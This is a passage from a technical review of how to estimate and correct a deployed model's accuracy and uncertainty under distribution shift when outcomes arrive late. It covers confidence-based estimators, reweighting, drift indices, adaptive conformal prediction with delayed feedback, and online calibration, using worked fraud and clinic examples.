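In a hospital, randomisation would mean withholding some alerts, which is hard to justify once doctors know that the treatment works. A safer option is to record the model's predictions before launch without showing them to anyone. The outcomes then show the risk under the care patients already get. They become less informative as patients and treatments change, and the hospital cannot repeat the exercise in the same way once doctors rely on alerts. Solozobov notes that large payment processors routinely run a new model alongside the old one before switching. The new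 model then can't affect the outcomes used to test it, but the old model still decides which payments go through, and so which outcomes the processor sees.

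## Estimating performance before the outcomes arrive

While outcomes are late or missing, a bank still has every recent input, every score and a stock of older labelled cases. Several methods use these data to estimate a model's current accuracy. Each assumes that some relation between inputs, scores and outcomes has stayed the same, which the bank cannot confirm from the unlabelled data.

### Average confidence as an estimate of accuracy

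If a model is calibrated on the new data, its average confidence equals its expected accuracy. A hundred predictions at 0.9 confidence and a hundred at 0.7 should include about 160 correct ones, so the estimated accuracy is 80%. Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, prove that this estimate is unbiased for a calibrated model and gets closer to the true accuracy as the batch grows.

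Accuracy is not very informative when the outcome being predicted is rare. *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence* (Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues, 2025) therefore extends the idea to precision and recall. If a bank flags every payment with a fraud score of 0.5 or more, precision is the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent, and recall is the share of fraudulent payments that are flagged.

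| Fraud score | Payments | Flagged | Expected frauds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 20 | Yes | 16 |
| 0.10 | 80 | No | 8 |
| 0.002 | 900 | No | 1.8 |

The bank should expect 16 correct flags, 4 false alarms and 9.8 missed frauds. That gives an estimated accuracy of 98.6%, a precision of 80% and a recall of 16/25.8, or 62%.

Now suppose that 1% of the lowest-scoring payments are fraudulent, not 0.2%. True accuracy is 97.9%, so the accuracy estimate was nearly right, but true recall is only 48%. *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2024) proves that the error in estimated accuracy cannot exceed the average gap between scores and outcome frequencies on the new data. In this example, the error and the gap are both 0.72 percentage points. Estimated recall has no such limit. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning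 Models* (2026) proposes calibrating each class separately, which improves accuracy estimates when some classes are rare.

Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues estimated accuracy on eight tabular datasets from batches of 500 cases. On in-distribution data, the average error of their estimates was at most 0.41 percentage points. The table shows results for six of the datasets after a shift.

| Dataset | Accuracy before shift | Accuracy after | Fall, in points | Error of the estimate after shift |
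|---|---|---|---|---|
| College Scorecard | 95.7% | 87.9% | 7.8 | 0.05 |
| Unemployment | 97.3% | 96.2% | 1.1 | 0.14 |
| Hospital readmission | 66.6% | 62.5% | 4.1 | 1.9 |
| Diabetes | 87.7% | 83.3% | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| Hypertension | 67.0% | 60.4% | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| ASSISTments | 94.2% | 58.6% | 35.6 | 31.6 |

For ASSISTments, which comes from an online tutoring system, the estimated accuracy must have been about 90%, but the model was right only 59% of the time. For hypertension, the estimate's error was almost as large as the fall in accuracy. For College Scorecard, the estimate was nearly perfect despite a calibration error of 3.5 points, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out.

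The method also gives a margin of error, which Kivimäki and colleagues derive from the confidences in each batch. This margin accounts for chance variation but not for miscalibration. On ASSISTments, the errors of individual batches stayed within about one point of their average, so the margin was narrow even though the estimate was badly wrong.

### Difference of confidences and thresholded confidence

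Two other methods also use confidence but don't require the model to be calibrated on the new data. Suppose developers tested an image classifier on 1,000 labelled photographs. On 800 easy ones, its confidence was 95% and it was right 95% of the time. On 200 hard ones, its confidence was around 60% and it was right 60% of the time. Overall, accuracy and average confidence were both 88%. A new batch of 1,000 contains 400 easy photographs and 600 hard ones, so average confidence falls to 74%.

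Guillory and colleagues proposed the difference of confidences in 2021. Its simplest form subtracts the fall in average confidence from the known accuracy:

estimated accuracy = old accuracy − (old average confidence − new average confidence)

This gives 88 − (88 − 74) = 74%, the same as average confidence, because the model was initially calibrated. For a model that started out five points overconfident, the formula would subtract those five points from its new average confidence. The estimate is therefore correct only if the gap between confidence and accuracy stays constant.

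In the full method, developers add synthetic noise to the old data to make many shifted datasets, then fit a regression that predicts accuracy from the change in confidence. The predicted gap between confidence and accuracy can then grow with the shift, but only as it did under the synthetic noise. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) reports a real shift on which methods of this type failed.

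Garg and colleagues propose average thresholded confidence instead. They choose a confidence threshold so that the share of old cases below it equals the old error rate. They then estimate the new error rate as the share of new cases below the same threshold. In the example, the model got 120 of the 1,000 old photographs wrong, so they would set the threshold to put 120 of the 200 hard ones below it. In the new batch, 360 of the 600 hard photographs should fall below it, which gives an estimated accuracy of 64%.

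Which estimate is better depends on how often the model is right on the hard photographs now.

| Accuracy on hard photographs | True accuracy | Average confidence | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, as before | 74% | 74% | 64% |
| 45% | 65% | 74% | 64% |

Thresholding counts every case below the threshold as wrong, so its estimate falls faster than average confidence when hard cases become more common. This makes the estimate too low if the model stays calibrated, but it helps if the shift makes the model overconfident.

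That may explain why tests of these methods disagree. Garg and colleagues mostly tested neural networks for images and text, which often become overconfident under shift. In their tests, thresholding was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods. Kivimäki and colleagues tested seven other types of classifier on artificial data under pure covariate shift, using batches of 500. These are the average errors in percentage points, with all scores calibrated on the old data.

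| True boundary between classes | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1.3 | 1.6 | 4.9 |
| Circle | 4.2 | 4.3 | 12.6 |

When the boundary was a straight line, thresholding did worst with a nearest-neighbour classifier, where estimates from uncalibrated scores were off by as much as 28 points. This classifier computes confidence as a share of votes among a few similar cases, so its scores can take only a few values, and there may have been no threshold that closely matched the old error rate. When the boundary was a circle, thresholding on calibrated scores did worst with logistic regression, where estimates were off by 44 to 65 points.

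Average confidence also failed when the model was too simple for the task. In the test with the circular boundary, the accuracy of logistic regression fell from 80% to 52%. Average confidence missed the new accuracy by 27 points, although the model's calibration error on the old data had been only 0.1 points. Logistic regression could only draw a straight boundary, so it gave similar scores to easy and hard cases, and its calibration depended on the old mix of the two. The accuracy of XGBoost, a more flexible model, fell from 92% to 87%, and its estimates stayed within about one point on average, which is roughly the error that chance alone causes in a batch of 500.

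Across all models and degrees of shift, the error in accuracy estimates from calibrated average confidence had a correlation of 0.98 or 0.99 with calibration error. Estimating accuracy this way is therefore as hard as keeping a model calibrated under shift.

### Agreement between models

A bank with several models can also look at how often they agree. *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (2023) describes the idea behind these methods, which is that agreement among models tends to rise and fall with their accuracy. Baek and colleagues developed a version in 2022 for neural networks:

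1. Train several networks and record how often each pair agrees on the old data and on the new data.
2. Fit a straight line that predicts new agreement from old agreement. This step needs no labels.
3. Use the same line to predict a network's new accuracy from its old accuracy.

The method assumes that accuracy follows the same line as agreement. Suppose that line is new = 1.2 × old − 0.30, leaving out a rescaling of the percentages. A network that was right 90% of the time on the old data should then be right 78% of the time on the new data.

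A simpler version estimates two networks' error rate by how often they disagree. Garg and colleagues found this less accurate than thresholding and noted that it needs calibration on the new data.

Solozobov points out that maintaining several models is expensive, and that comparing them cannot reveal a change that affects them all in the same way. If every model the bank has classifies a new kind of fraud as genuine, the models will agree and the estimated accuracy will stay high.

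### Reweighting old cases

Under covariate shift, an analyst can correct the calibration first and then average the confidences. Białek and colleagues do this in four steps:

1. Mix old and new inputs and train a classifier to tell them apart. Let h(x) be its probability that input x is new.
2. Give each old case the weight (number of old cases / number of new cases) · h(x) / (1 − h(x)).
3. Refit the calibration curve on the old labelled cases with these weights.
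4. Apply the curve to the new scores and average the results.

In the earlier payment example, with equal numbers of old and new payments, h is 0.9/1.4 = 0.64 for a purchase abroad. That gives the same weight of 1.8 as before, so the refitted curve maps 0.80 to 0.72.

Białek and colleagues tested the method on 959 combinations of model and dataset from US census records. They trained the models on 2015 data, fitted the estimators on 2016 data, and compared the estimates with outcomes in 2017 and 2018. Their method beat every alternative they tried on all three performance measures.

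The weights are hard to estimate when only a few of many inputs change. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) reports a test of this case with linear models, in which its own method had a detection power of 0.848 and the existing methods had about 0.14.

Reweighting also fails if p(y | x) changes, and *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that most label-free estimators share this limit. It examines cases where the population changes at the same time as data errors appear. For instance, if a software update started recording foreign purchases in the wrong currency, a recorded amount of 200 would no longer mean what it did in the old data.

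### Estimating a new base rate

If the shift is a label shift, the analyst needs only the new base rate, because the odds formula then corrects every prediction. The new rate changes how often the model predicts each class, so an analyst can work backwards from the predictions. If π is the new share of patients with the disease,

share flagged = π · (share of sick patients flagged) + (1 − π) · (share of healthy patients flagged)

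In the earlier clinic example, the symptom appears in 80% of patients with the disease and 20% of those without it. When the share of patients with the symptom rises to 41%, the estimated share with the disease is π = (0.41 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.35.

Saerens and colleagues use predicted probabilities instead of yes-or-no flags. Their procedure starts from the old base rate and averages the predicted probabilities over the new patients to get a new rate. It then adjusts the original predictions to that rate and repeats. At the clinic, the initial predicted probability is 0.50 for patients with the symptom and 0.06 for the others. The estimated rate rises from 20% to 24%, 27% and 30% over the first three rounds, and settles at 35%.

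Small errors matter a great deal when the outcome is rare. Suppose a fraud model is estimated to flag half of all frauds and 1% of genuine payments, and it now flags 1.2% of all payments. The formula gives a fraud rate of 0.41%. If the model actually flags 1.1% of genuine payments, the fraud rate is 0.20%.

The estimate is also wrong if the shift is not a label shift. For example, if a harmless infection causes the extra symptoms, the disease rate is still 20%, but both methods give 35%.

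### Why no method works for every shift

The clinic example shows why all of these methods need an assumption. Suppose the clinic's doctors predict disease when a patient has the symptom and no disease otherwise. Before the change, this rule was right for 80% of patients. After the change, 41% of patients have the symptom under all three explanations, but the rule's accuracy depends on which explanation is true.

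| What happened | Kind of shift | Accuracy now |
|---|---|---|
| More people with the symptom decided to come in | Covariate | 76% |
| The disease spread | Label | 80% |
| A harmless infection began to cause the same symptom | Concept | 71% |

An estimator can use only the old labelled cases and the new unlabelled ones. These are the same in all three situations, so it must give the same estimate in each. The true values run from 71% to 80%, so any estimate will be at least 4.5 points off in at least one situation, however many more unlabelled patients are added.

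Garg and colleagues prove more generally that an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data can be worked out if and only if the old data, the new inputs and the assumptions together determine p(y | x) on the new data. The clinic example shows why this condition is necessary. The clinic's rule and a rule that calls everybody healthy differ only for patients with the symptom, so the difference between their accuracies shows how many of those patients are ill. A method that could estimate the accuracy of every possible rule would therefore also give the outcome probabilities, and with them the best possible rule.

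Knowing that the shift is either a covariate shift or a label shift, but not which, is also not enough to estimate performance. Garg and colleagues give an example with two bell curves in which the two assumptions imply different error rates for every classifier, so no method can be right under both.

Weaker assumptions are sometimes enough to estimate performance. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) proves that performance can be identified, under stated conditions, when the labels and a few of the inputs shift together. The analyst still has to justify those conditions from knowledge of the clinic, because they can't be checked against its unlabelled records.

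### Detecting a shift and detecting harm

Many companies do not estimate accuracy at all and only monitor whether the inputs or scores have changed. A common measure in finance is the population stability index (PSI), which sorts cases into groups and compares their shares:

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) · ln(new share / old share)

Solozobov reports that firms usually treat a PSI above 0.2 as a significant change. In the payment example, when the share of purchases made abroad rises from 50% to 90%, the PSI is 0.88 and accuracy falls from 80% to 72%. If the share made at home rises to 90% instead, the PSI is the same but accuracy rises to 88%. The PSI measures the size of the change, not whether it does harm.

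Solozobov's study shows the same problem on a public dataset of 590,540 online payments, 3.5% of them fraudulent. Solozobov trained a simple fraud model on the first 30 days of data, then monitored its scores, its uncertainty and 52 inputs over five further 30-day windows.

The drift in these windows was artificial. Solozobov simulated covariate drift by adding growing amounts of random noise to three inputs, including the payment amount. He simulated concept drift by leaving the inputs alone and relabelling more and more frauds as genuine payments, until the recorded fraud rate was 0.2%. Mixed drift combined such noise with changed labels. The table gives the model's F1, which combines precision and recall; higher is better.

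| Injected drift | F1, first window | F1, last window | Windows in which the monitors detected drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.178 | 0.142 | Not applicable |
| Covariate | 0.179 | 0.123 | 5 of 5 |
| Mixed | 0.171 | 0.041 | 5 of 5 |
| Concept, with unchanged inputs | 0.162 | 0.008 | 0 of 5 |

In the first window, the monitors detected covariate drift that had not hurt the model's performance, but they detected nothing in the last window of the concept drift test, where F1 had fallen almost to zero.

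The zero follows from the design because the inputs and scores were identical to those in the run without drift. The monitors detected all the covariate and mixed drift, but the injected noise pushed the input monitor to its limit in every window, so this result does not show how well they detect mild drift. Solozobov counted drift as detected when the combined monitoring score was more than 0.05 below its value in the same window without drift. A real bank could not apply this rule because it has no drift-free copy of its data.

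The concept drift also differed from real new fraud. Relabelling frauds as genuine lowers the fraud rate, but a successful new trick adds frauds among payments that look genuine.

Solozobov also simulated blind periods of 30 to 180 days and scored how well the available evidence supported decisions, from 0 to 1. By day 60 the score was 0.42 without drift and 0.24 with concept drift. These figures come from decay formulas that Solozobov chose, including one in which evidence loses about 2% of its freshness a day, rather than from observations of a bank waiting for labels.

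Another approach is to learn which signals have preceded losses in performance. Lebichot and colleagues did this in 2025 with PRODEM, a method for card fraud systems. As Solozobov describes it, a second model predicts the fraud model's loss of performance from signals that are available without labels. PSI does not estimate this loss.

PRODEM assumes that the signals that accompanied past losses will accompany future ones, so it too would miss a new kind of fraud that leaves those signals unchanged. Solozobov adds that its monthly predictions are too infrequent for daily or weekly decisions and that it gives no bounds on its error. The data belong to Mastercard and are not open to other researchers.

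### What a few prompt labels add

A small random sample of new cases with quick, reliable labels can answer questions that no amount of unlabelled data can. In the photograph example, the model's average confidence was 74%. If someone labels 200 random photographs from the new batch and the model is right on 65% of them, the margin of error is about seven points, so we can conclude that the model has probably become overconfident without assuming anything about the kind of shift.

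Labels are most useful where the competing explanations make different predictions. At the clinic, the chance of disease given the symptom is 50%, 68% or 39%, depending on which explanation is correct. Giving a rapid test to 100 random patients with the symptom would estimate this chance to within about ten percentage points, which is precise enough to distinguish a spreading disease (68%) from a harmless infection (39%). Reliably distinguishing 50% from 39% would take about 400 patients.

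Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, use such a sample to find where a model fails as well as how often. They record whether the old model was right on each newly labelled case, then train a second, "audit" model to predict whether the old model is right from the inputs, the old model's confidence and other signals. With two classes, the audit model's output also corrects the old model's probabilities. If the old model classifies a payment as genuine but the audit model estimates only a 30% chance that this is right, the corrected probability of fraud is 70%. The method requires no assumption about how the new data differ from the old, but it relies on future cases resembling the new sample.

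The model's own predictions cannot replace these labels. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) used the model's predictions to set the size of prediction sets meant to contain the true class 80% of the time. On noisy photographs from 100 classes, the sets contained it only 26% to 42% of the time.

In card fraud, the first labels come from investigators' calls about the most suspicious payments. These are not a random sample, so the bank also has to check some low-scoring payments. Solozobov recommends scheduling checks against true outcomes at intervals shorter than the longest gap in evidence the bank will tolerate.

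## Updating uncertainty with late outcomes

When outcomes arrive, developers can use them to correct a model's uncertainty estimates as well as to retrain the model. The correction often involves fitting only one or two numbers, so it needs far fewer labels than retraining. Some methods have guarantees that hold however the data change, but these guarantees apply to long-run averages and are weaker when outcomes arrive late.

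### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a model's single answer with a set of answers, or an interval of numbers, that should contain the true outcome at a chosen rate, such as 90%. It works with any model. Developers first choose a score for how badly a possible outcome fits the prediction. For a classifier, this can be one minus the probability of the class. For a numerical forecast, it can be the distance between the forecast and the outcome. Then they follow three steps:

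1. Compute the score of the true outcome for each of 99 labelled cases that the model did not train on.
2. Take the 90th smallest of these scores as the threshold.
3. For a new case, include every possible outcome that scores at or below the threshold.

The coverage guarantee requires the 99 old cases and the new one to be exchangeable, which means every order of the 100 cases is equally likely. The new case's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It falls at or below the threshold if its rank is 90 or lower, so the set contains the true outcome with 90% probability. The model need not be accurate or calibrated, though a poor model produces larger sets.

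The 90% coverage is an average over all cases, so it can fail when the mix of cases changes, just as calibration can. If coverage is 98% for purchases at home and 82% for purchases abroad, a rise in the share abroad from 50% to 90% lowers overall coverage from 90% to about 84%.

### A fixed threshold under changed settings

Coverage can fall much further than that, even when the data stay the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, tested eight small language models on multiple-choice and classification tasks. They changed only the models' settings, using 12 combinations of four temperatures and three levels of quantization (storing the weights with fewer bits to save memory).

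The table shows average coverage when the models ran with 4-bit weights and a temperature of 0.5. The target was 0.90. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of the MMLU test.

| Task | Threshold from the same settings | Average over thresholds from other settings | Worst of the other settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.902 | 0.639 | 0.508 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.912 | 0.827 | 0.789 |
| DBpedia-14 | 0.901 | 0.863 | 0.827 |

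Changing the temperature can exclude the right answer even when the threshold stays the same. Suppose a model chooses between two answers and gives the right one a probability of 0.30 at temperature 1. Its score is one minus that probability, or 0.70, so a threshold of 0.75 includes it. Halving the temperature squares the odds, which lowers the probability to 0.155 and raises the score to 0.845, above the threshold.

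The damage varied a good deal between models. When Doula and Mühlhäuser kept the 4-bit weights and averaged over the four running temperatures, the worst coverage on DBpedia-14 was 0.22 for one model and 0.89 for another. A change of settings that is harmless for one model may therefore harm another.

They can repair this failure without new outcomes by running the old labelled questions under the new settings and refitting the threshold. If they don't know which settings will apply, they can use the largest threshold across all combinations of settings. This restored coverage in nearly every test but made the prediction sets larger. Neither repair is enough under concept shift, because the old labels are out of date.

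### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, let the threshold follow the outcomes. Their method keeps a level αₜ, the error rate it uses to choose the threshold for prediction t. A lower level gives a larger set. After each outcome, the level moves:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here α is the target error rate, errₜ is 1 if the set missed the outcome and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With a target of 0.10 and a step size of 0.01, a miss lowers the level by 0.009 and a hit raises it by 0.001. Nine hits cancel one miss, so the level settles only where about 10% of the sets miss.

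The proof of long-run coverage is short. Adding up the updates over T predictions gives

αₜ₊₁ − α₁ = γ · Σ(α − errₜ), where the left side uses t = T

The level cannot drift far. Below 0, the set contains every possible outcome and cannot miss, so the level rises again. Above 1, the set is empty and always misses, so the level falls. It therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ, which limits the left side of the equation and gives

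|observed error rate − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

This holds for any sequence of data. Starting from a level of 0.10 with γ = 0.01, the bound is 0.91 after 100 predictions, which is too loose to be useful, and 0.009 after 10,000.

Such a bound does not limit the error rate in any particular week. A system that makes one prediction a day could miss every day for one week, hit every day for the next nine weeks, and have an error rate of exactly 10% over the ten weeks. The later hits may also come from intervals too wide to be useful, since even an interval that includes every number counts as a hit.

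A larger step size shortens periods of poor coverage but makes the sets swing between too small and too large. Gibbs and Candès used 0.005 to predict the daily volatility of share prices. They show results for four of 12 stocks, chosen because a fixed level clearly failed on them. With the fixed level, coverage over two-year windows moved far from 90%, especially for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 crisis. With the adaptive level, coverage varied no more than would be expected by chance. But a two-year window holds about 500 trading days, so a week in which every set missed the outcome would lower its coverage by only about one percentage point. The test also involved little delay, since each outcome arrived the next day.

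### Late outcomes: separate levels or one

El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, study the same update when each outcome arrives τ steps after its prediction:

αₜ₊τ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

With a delay of 5, the first outcome adjusts the level for prediction 6, which in turn adjusts the level for prediction 11. Predictions 2, 7 and 12 form another sequence, which has no effect on the first. The method thus splits into τ interleaved sequences, and each behaves like the original method without delay, only slower. El Halabi and Brandt apply the original proof to each sequence and add up the results. If all the sequences start at the same level, the bound is

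τ · (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

which is τ times the bound without delay. After 10,000 predictions, a delay of 20 raises it from 0.009 to 0.18.

Suppose a sudden shift makes every interval miss until the level has fallen from 0.10 to 0.01. Each miss lowers the level by 0.009, so this takes ten updates. With a delay of 1, ten updates take about 10 steps. With a delay of 20, each sequence updates only once every 20 steps, so they take about 200 steps, and all 200 intervals miss.

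An alternative is to keep one level and update it whenever an outcome arrives. In the same example, the level stays fixed for 20 steps, then changes at every step and reaches 0.01 at step 30. By then, 19 more misses have yet to arrive. They push the level down to −0.16, and the intervals stay infinitely wide for nearly 180 steps while the level climbs back to zero.

Wang, Zhou and Dobriban (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization*, analyse a method of this second kind, which adjusts the threshold directly. If at most P outcomes are pending at any time, the gap between the error rate and its target after T predictions is at most

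(1/γ + 2P · max(α, 1 − α)) / T

For P = 20 and the same step size, this bound is 0.014 after 10,000 predictions. Delay adds to this bound but multiplies the one for interleaved sequences, much as it did in Joulani and colleagues' two kinds of regret bound. To limit overshoot, Wang and colleagues keep the step size below 0.5 divided by the delay. Pending misses can then move the threshold by at most about 0.45 when scores range from 0 to 1.

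The method was tested on electricity prices, air pollution, river floods and consumer complaints, with delays from one hour to 60 days. The delays for complaints are assumed, because the database does not record when a company closed a case. Overall coverage was between 0.899 and 0.900 on all four, against a target of 0.90. These figures are averages over whole test periods, so they don't show what coverage was just after a shift.

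Both designs must handle delays that vary. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) uses interleaved copies, so it needs a known maximum delay. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) updates a single level as outcomes arrive and discards any that take longer than a set limit. The bound from Wang and colleagues allows outcomes to arrive in any order, but statistical monitoring may need a further assumption about the delays. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) proves that late labels only slow its detection of a problem and don't invalidate its guarantee, provided that lateness is unrelated to the outcome. Purchase data violate that condition because labels settle sooner for buyers than for non-buyers.

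### The ratio of delay to memory

Awad and Sengar measured the delay against how long a change lasts. El Halabi and Brandt instead divide it by the memory L of the forecast errors, meaning how long past errors stay informative:

r = τ / L

In the simplest case, each error equals φ times the previous one plus new noise. The correlation between errors k steps apart is φᵏ, which falls to 37% after L = −1/ln φ steps. For φ = 0.6, L is about 2 steps, so a delay of 20 steps gives r of about 10. For φ = 0.99, L is about 100 steps, and the same delay gives r of about 0.2.

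To test the idea, El Halabi and Brandt simulated several kinds of forecast errors, usually over 7,000 steps, with delays from 1 to 40. They measured performance by the interval score, which adds a penalty for misses to the width of each interval. At a target of 0.10, the penalty is 20 times the distance by which the interval missed. If performance depends mainly on the ratio, systems with the same ratio should get similar scores even when their delays differ. The table shows how much less the scores varied when the researchers grouped results by ratio instead of by delay.

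| Behaviour of the forecast errors | Fall in scatter |
|---|---|
| Each error resembles the previous one | 79% |
| Large errors cluster, but their signs are random | 46% |
| The average switches between two values | 9% |
| The spread switches between two values | 27% |
| Both switch | 10% |

In the first case, behaviour changed at a ratio of about 1. Below that, large steps worked best, and the method could use the similarity between old and new errors. With φ = 0.99 and a delay of 1, the score was 2.3, compared with about 4.15 for independent errors (lower is better), but coverage fell to between 0.83 and 0.86. Above a ratio of 1, the advantage disappeared and small steps usually worked best. When errors were independent, delay made no difference because past errors didn't help predict later ones.

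To measure the worst stretches of coverage, El Halabi and Brandt also recorded the largest gap between the error rate and its target over any run of 100 or 250 steps. These gaps generally grew with delay, but the ratio did not explain them, because systems with the same ratio had gaps of different sizes. This is a serious limitation for a hospital or bank worried about one bad month.

The ratio was more useful for deciding whether to widen intervals after large recent errors, as forecasters often do. In the simulations with clustered errors, widening generally helped when the delay was shorter than the memory, but did harm as the delay approached and exceeded it. The volatile period was often over by the time the outcome occurred. Intervals scaled to the true volatility at that time kept their advantage, so the outdated estimate was the main cause of the harm. In the simulations where the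 spread switched, grouping by the ratio cut the scatter in the benefit of this adjustment by more than 80%.

A sudden, permanent change has no memory length, so El Halabi and Brandt tested such changes separately. Longer delays generally made the drop in coverage deeper but didn't consistently make it last longer. After a jump of four standard deviations in the average error, coverage took 131 steps to recover with a delay of 5 and 114 with a delay of 40. This is partly because they chose the best step size for each delay in hindsight, and it was larger for the longest delays. Operators of a live system have to choose the step size before the shift happens. El Halabi and Brandt also measured coverage over the previous 100 steps, which makes even a quick recovery look slow.

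### Refitting on a recent window of labels

Conformal methods adjust sets and intervals. To correct the probabilities themselves, developers can refit the temperature every day or week on the most recent labelled cases. They have to decide how many cases to use.

Recalibrating a model that gives every prediction the same confidence only requires setting that confidence to the model's current accuracy. In this example, accuracy is around 80% and falling by 0.1 percentage points a day, and 20 labels arrive each day. Estimating accuracy from the labels that arrived in the last w days uses 20w labels, which gives a typical chance error of 40/√(20w) points. If labels arrive d days late, the average case in this window is d + w/2 days old, so the estimate is also too high by 0.1 × (d + w/2) points. The table combines the two errors as the square root of the sum of their squares.

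| Window | Chance error | Error from old data, 30-day delay | Combined, 30-day delay | Combined, no delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 4.0 | 3.3 | 5.2 | 4.0 |
| 15 days | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| 25 days | 1.8 | 4.3 | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| 100 days | 0.9 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 5.1 |

The 5-day window gives a noisy estimate, while the 100-day window relies too much on old data. Delay doubles the smallest achievable error, from 2.2 points to 4.4, and shortens the best window. No choice of window removes the three points of error caused by the delay itself.

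Wang and colleagues used a very long window on electricity data, refitting their model every 500 half-hours on all the labels that had arrived since the start. Price spikes had become rarer, but the model still gave them an average probability of 4.2% when they occurred 1.8% of the time. Acting directly on these probabilities led to many unnecessary cuts in electricity use. Choosing actions with the adaptive prediction sets reduced the excess cost by 42%. A simpler method, which used past errors to correct each action's predicted cost, achieved most of that reduction.

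After a sudden shift, a longer window sometimes restores coverage faster than a shorter one. In simulations, El Halabi and Brandt set interval widths from either the last 100 or the last 250 errors. The shorter window restored coverage faster in 24 of the 28 tests where the average error jumped. When the spread of the errors changed instead, the longer window was faster in 27 of 35 tests. The shorter window used smaller step sizes in those tests, which probably slowed it down.

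The type of correction also matters. Platt scaling, an older method than temperature scaling, fits two numbers to a model's log-odds s:

adjusted probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·s + b)))

Temperature scaling is the special case of Platt scaling with b = 0 and a = 1/T. Including b lets Platt scaling correct for a changed base rate. In the earlier clinic example, setting a = 1 and b = ln 2.15 corrects 0.50 to 0.68, which no temperature could do. Gupta and Ramdas (2023), in *Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating*, note that Platt scaling works well with few labels. Their version updates a and b continually as the data drift, so it needs no fixed window. It also adds a correction for cases where even the best Platt curve is miscalibrated.

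### Guarantees from online-calibration theory

Theorists have asked whether a forecaster can stay calibrated with no assumptions about the data. In the standard setting, the forecaster states a probability, sees the outcome and moves on to the next round. The total calibration error after T rounds is

Σₚ n(p) · |frequency of the event when the forecast was p − p|

where n(p) is the number of times the forecaster said p. Dividing by T gives an expected calibration error with a separate bin for every stated probability.

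If a forecaster follows a predictable rule, an opponent who knows it can prevent the event whenever the forecast is 0.5 or higher and cause it whenever the forecast is lower, so every forecast is wrong by at least 0.5. Forecasters avoid this by choosing partly at random between nearby probabilities. Classical algorithms that do this keep the total calibration error over T forecasts to about T^(2/3), so the average error shrinks towards zero as T grows. According to *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (2026), theorists first beat this rate in 2025, but only by a small constant in the exponent.

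These algorithms guard against the worst case and can be wasteful when the world changes little. Liu, Luo and Ratliff (2026), in *Adaptive Calibration in Non-Stationary Environments*, give algorithms that adjust to the amount of change without knowing it in advance. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their bound on the total error is the smaller of

√T + (TC)^(1/3) and √(WT)

Here W is the number of stretches within which the event's probability stays constant, and C is the total distance of these probabilities from their median. Over a million rounds, the average error would be about 0.001 if the probability never changed, 0.002 if it changed three times, and 0.01 if it changed arbitrarily.

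This setting has limited use for deployed models. The forecaster receives no inputs, so it could be perfectly calibrated by giving every patient the same risk. It also receives each outcome immediately after the forecast, so the guarantee does not cover delayed labels.

*An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) addresses both. Multicalibration requires forecast errors to average out overall and within many groups of cases, such as purchases abroad with a fraud score near 0.2. Farina and Perdomo believe they are the first to study it with delayed outcomes. Their example is a doctor who predicts whether patients have a disease and learns the answers at follow-up visits, after varying delays that nobody knows in advance. They also consider outcomes that stay hidden, such as whether refused loan applicants would have repaid. In that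 setting, the forecaster must sometimes issue a forecast that leads to a loan whatever the risk, at the same cost as the random approvals described earlier.

With delays dₜ, their bound on the total error grows in proportion to

√(T + Σ dₜ)

The average error therefore still shrinks towards zero unless the delays keep growing about as fast as the number of rounds. But it can shrink slowly. If a bank forecasts in daily batches and waits 30 days for labels, the bound on its average error after T days is about √(31/T), ignoring constants, or 0.29 after one year and 0.09 after ten. Real data are rarely as difficult as the worst case, so the bank would probably do better, but the theorem alone would provide little assurance about this month's forecasts.

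## Records from hospitals and other long-running systems

Researchers chose or simulated most of the shifts described so far. Much of the evidence on natural shifts comes from hospitals, because they keep dated records of patients and their outcomes. In many of these records, a model kept ranking patients well for years while its predicted probabilities matched the observed outcome rates less and less closely.

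The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who has the outcome than to a random patient who does not. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The AUROC depends only on the order of the predictions, so it does not measure their calibration.

### Kidney injury and heart surgery

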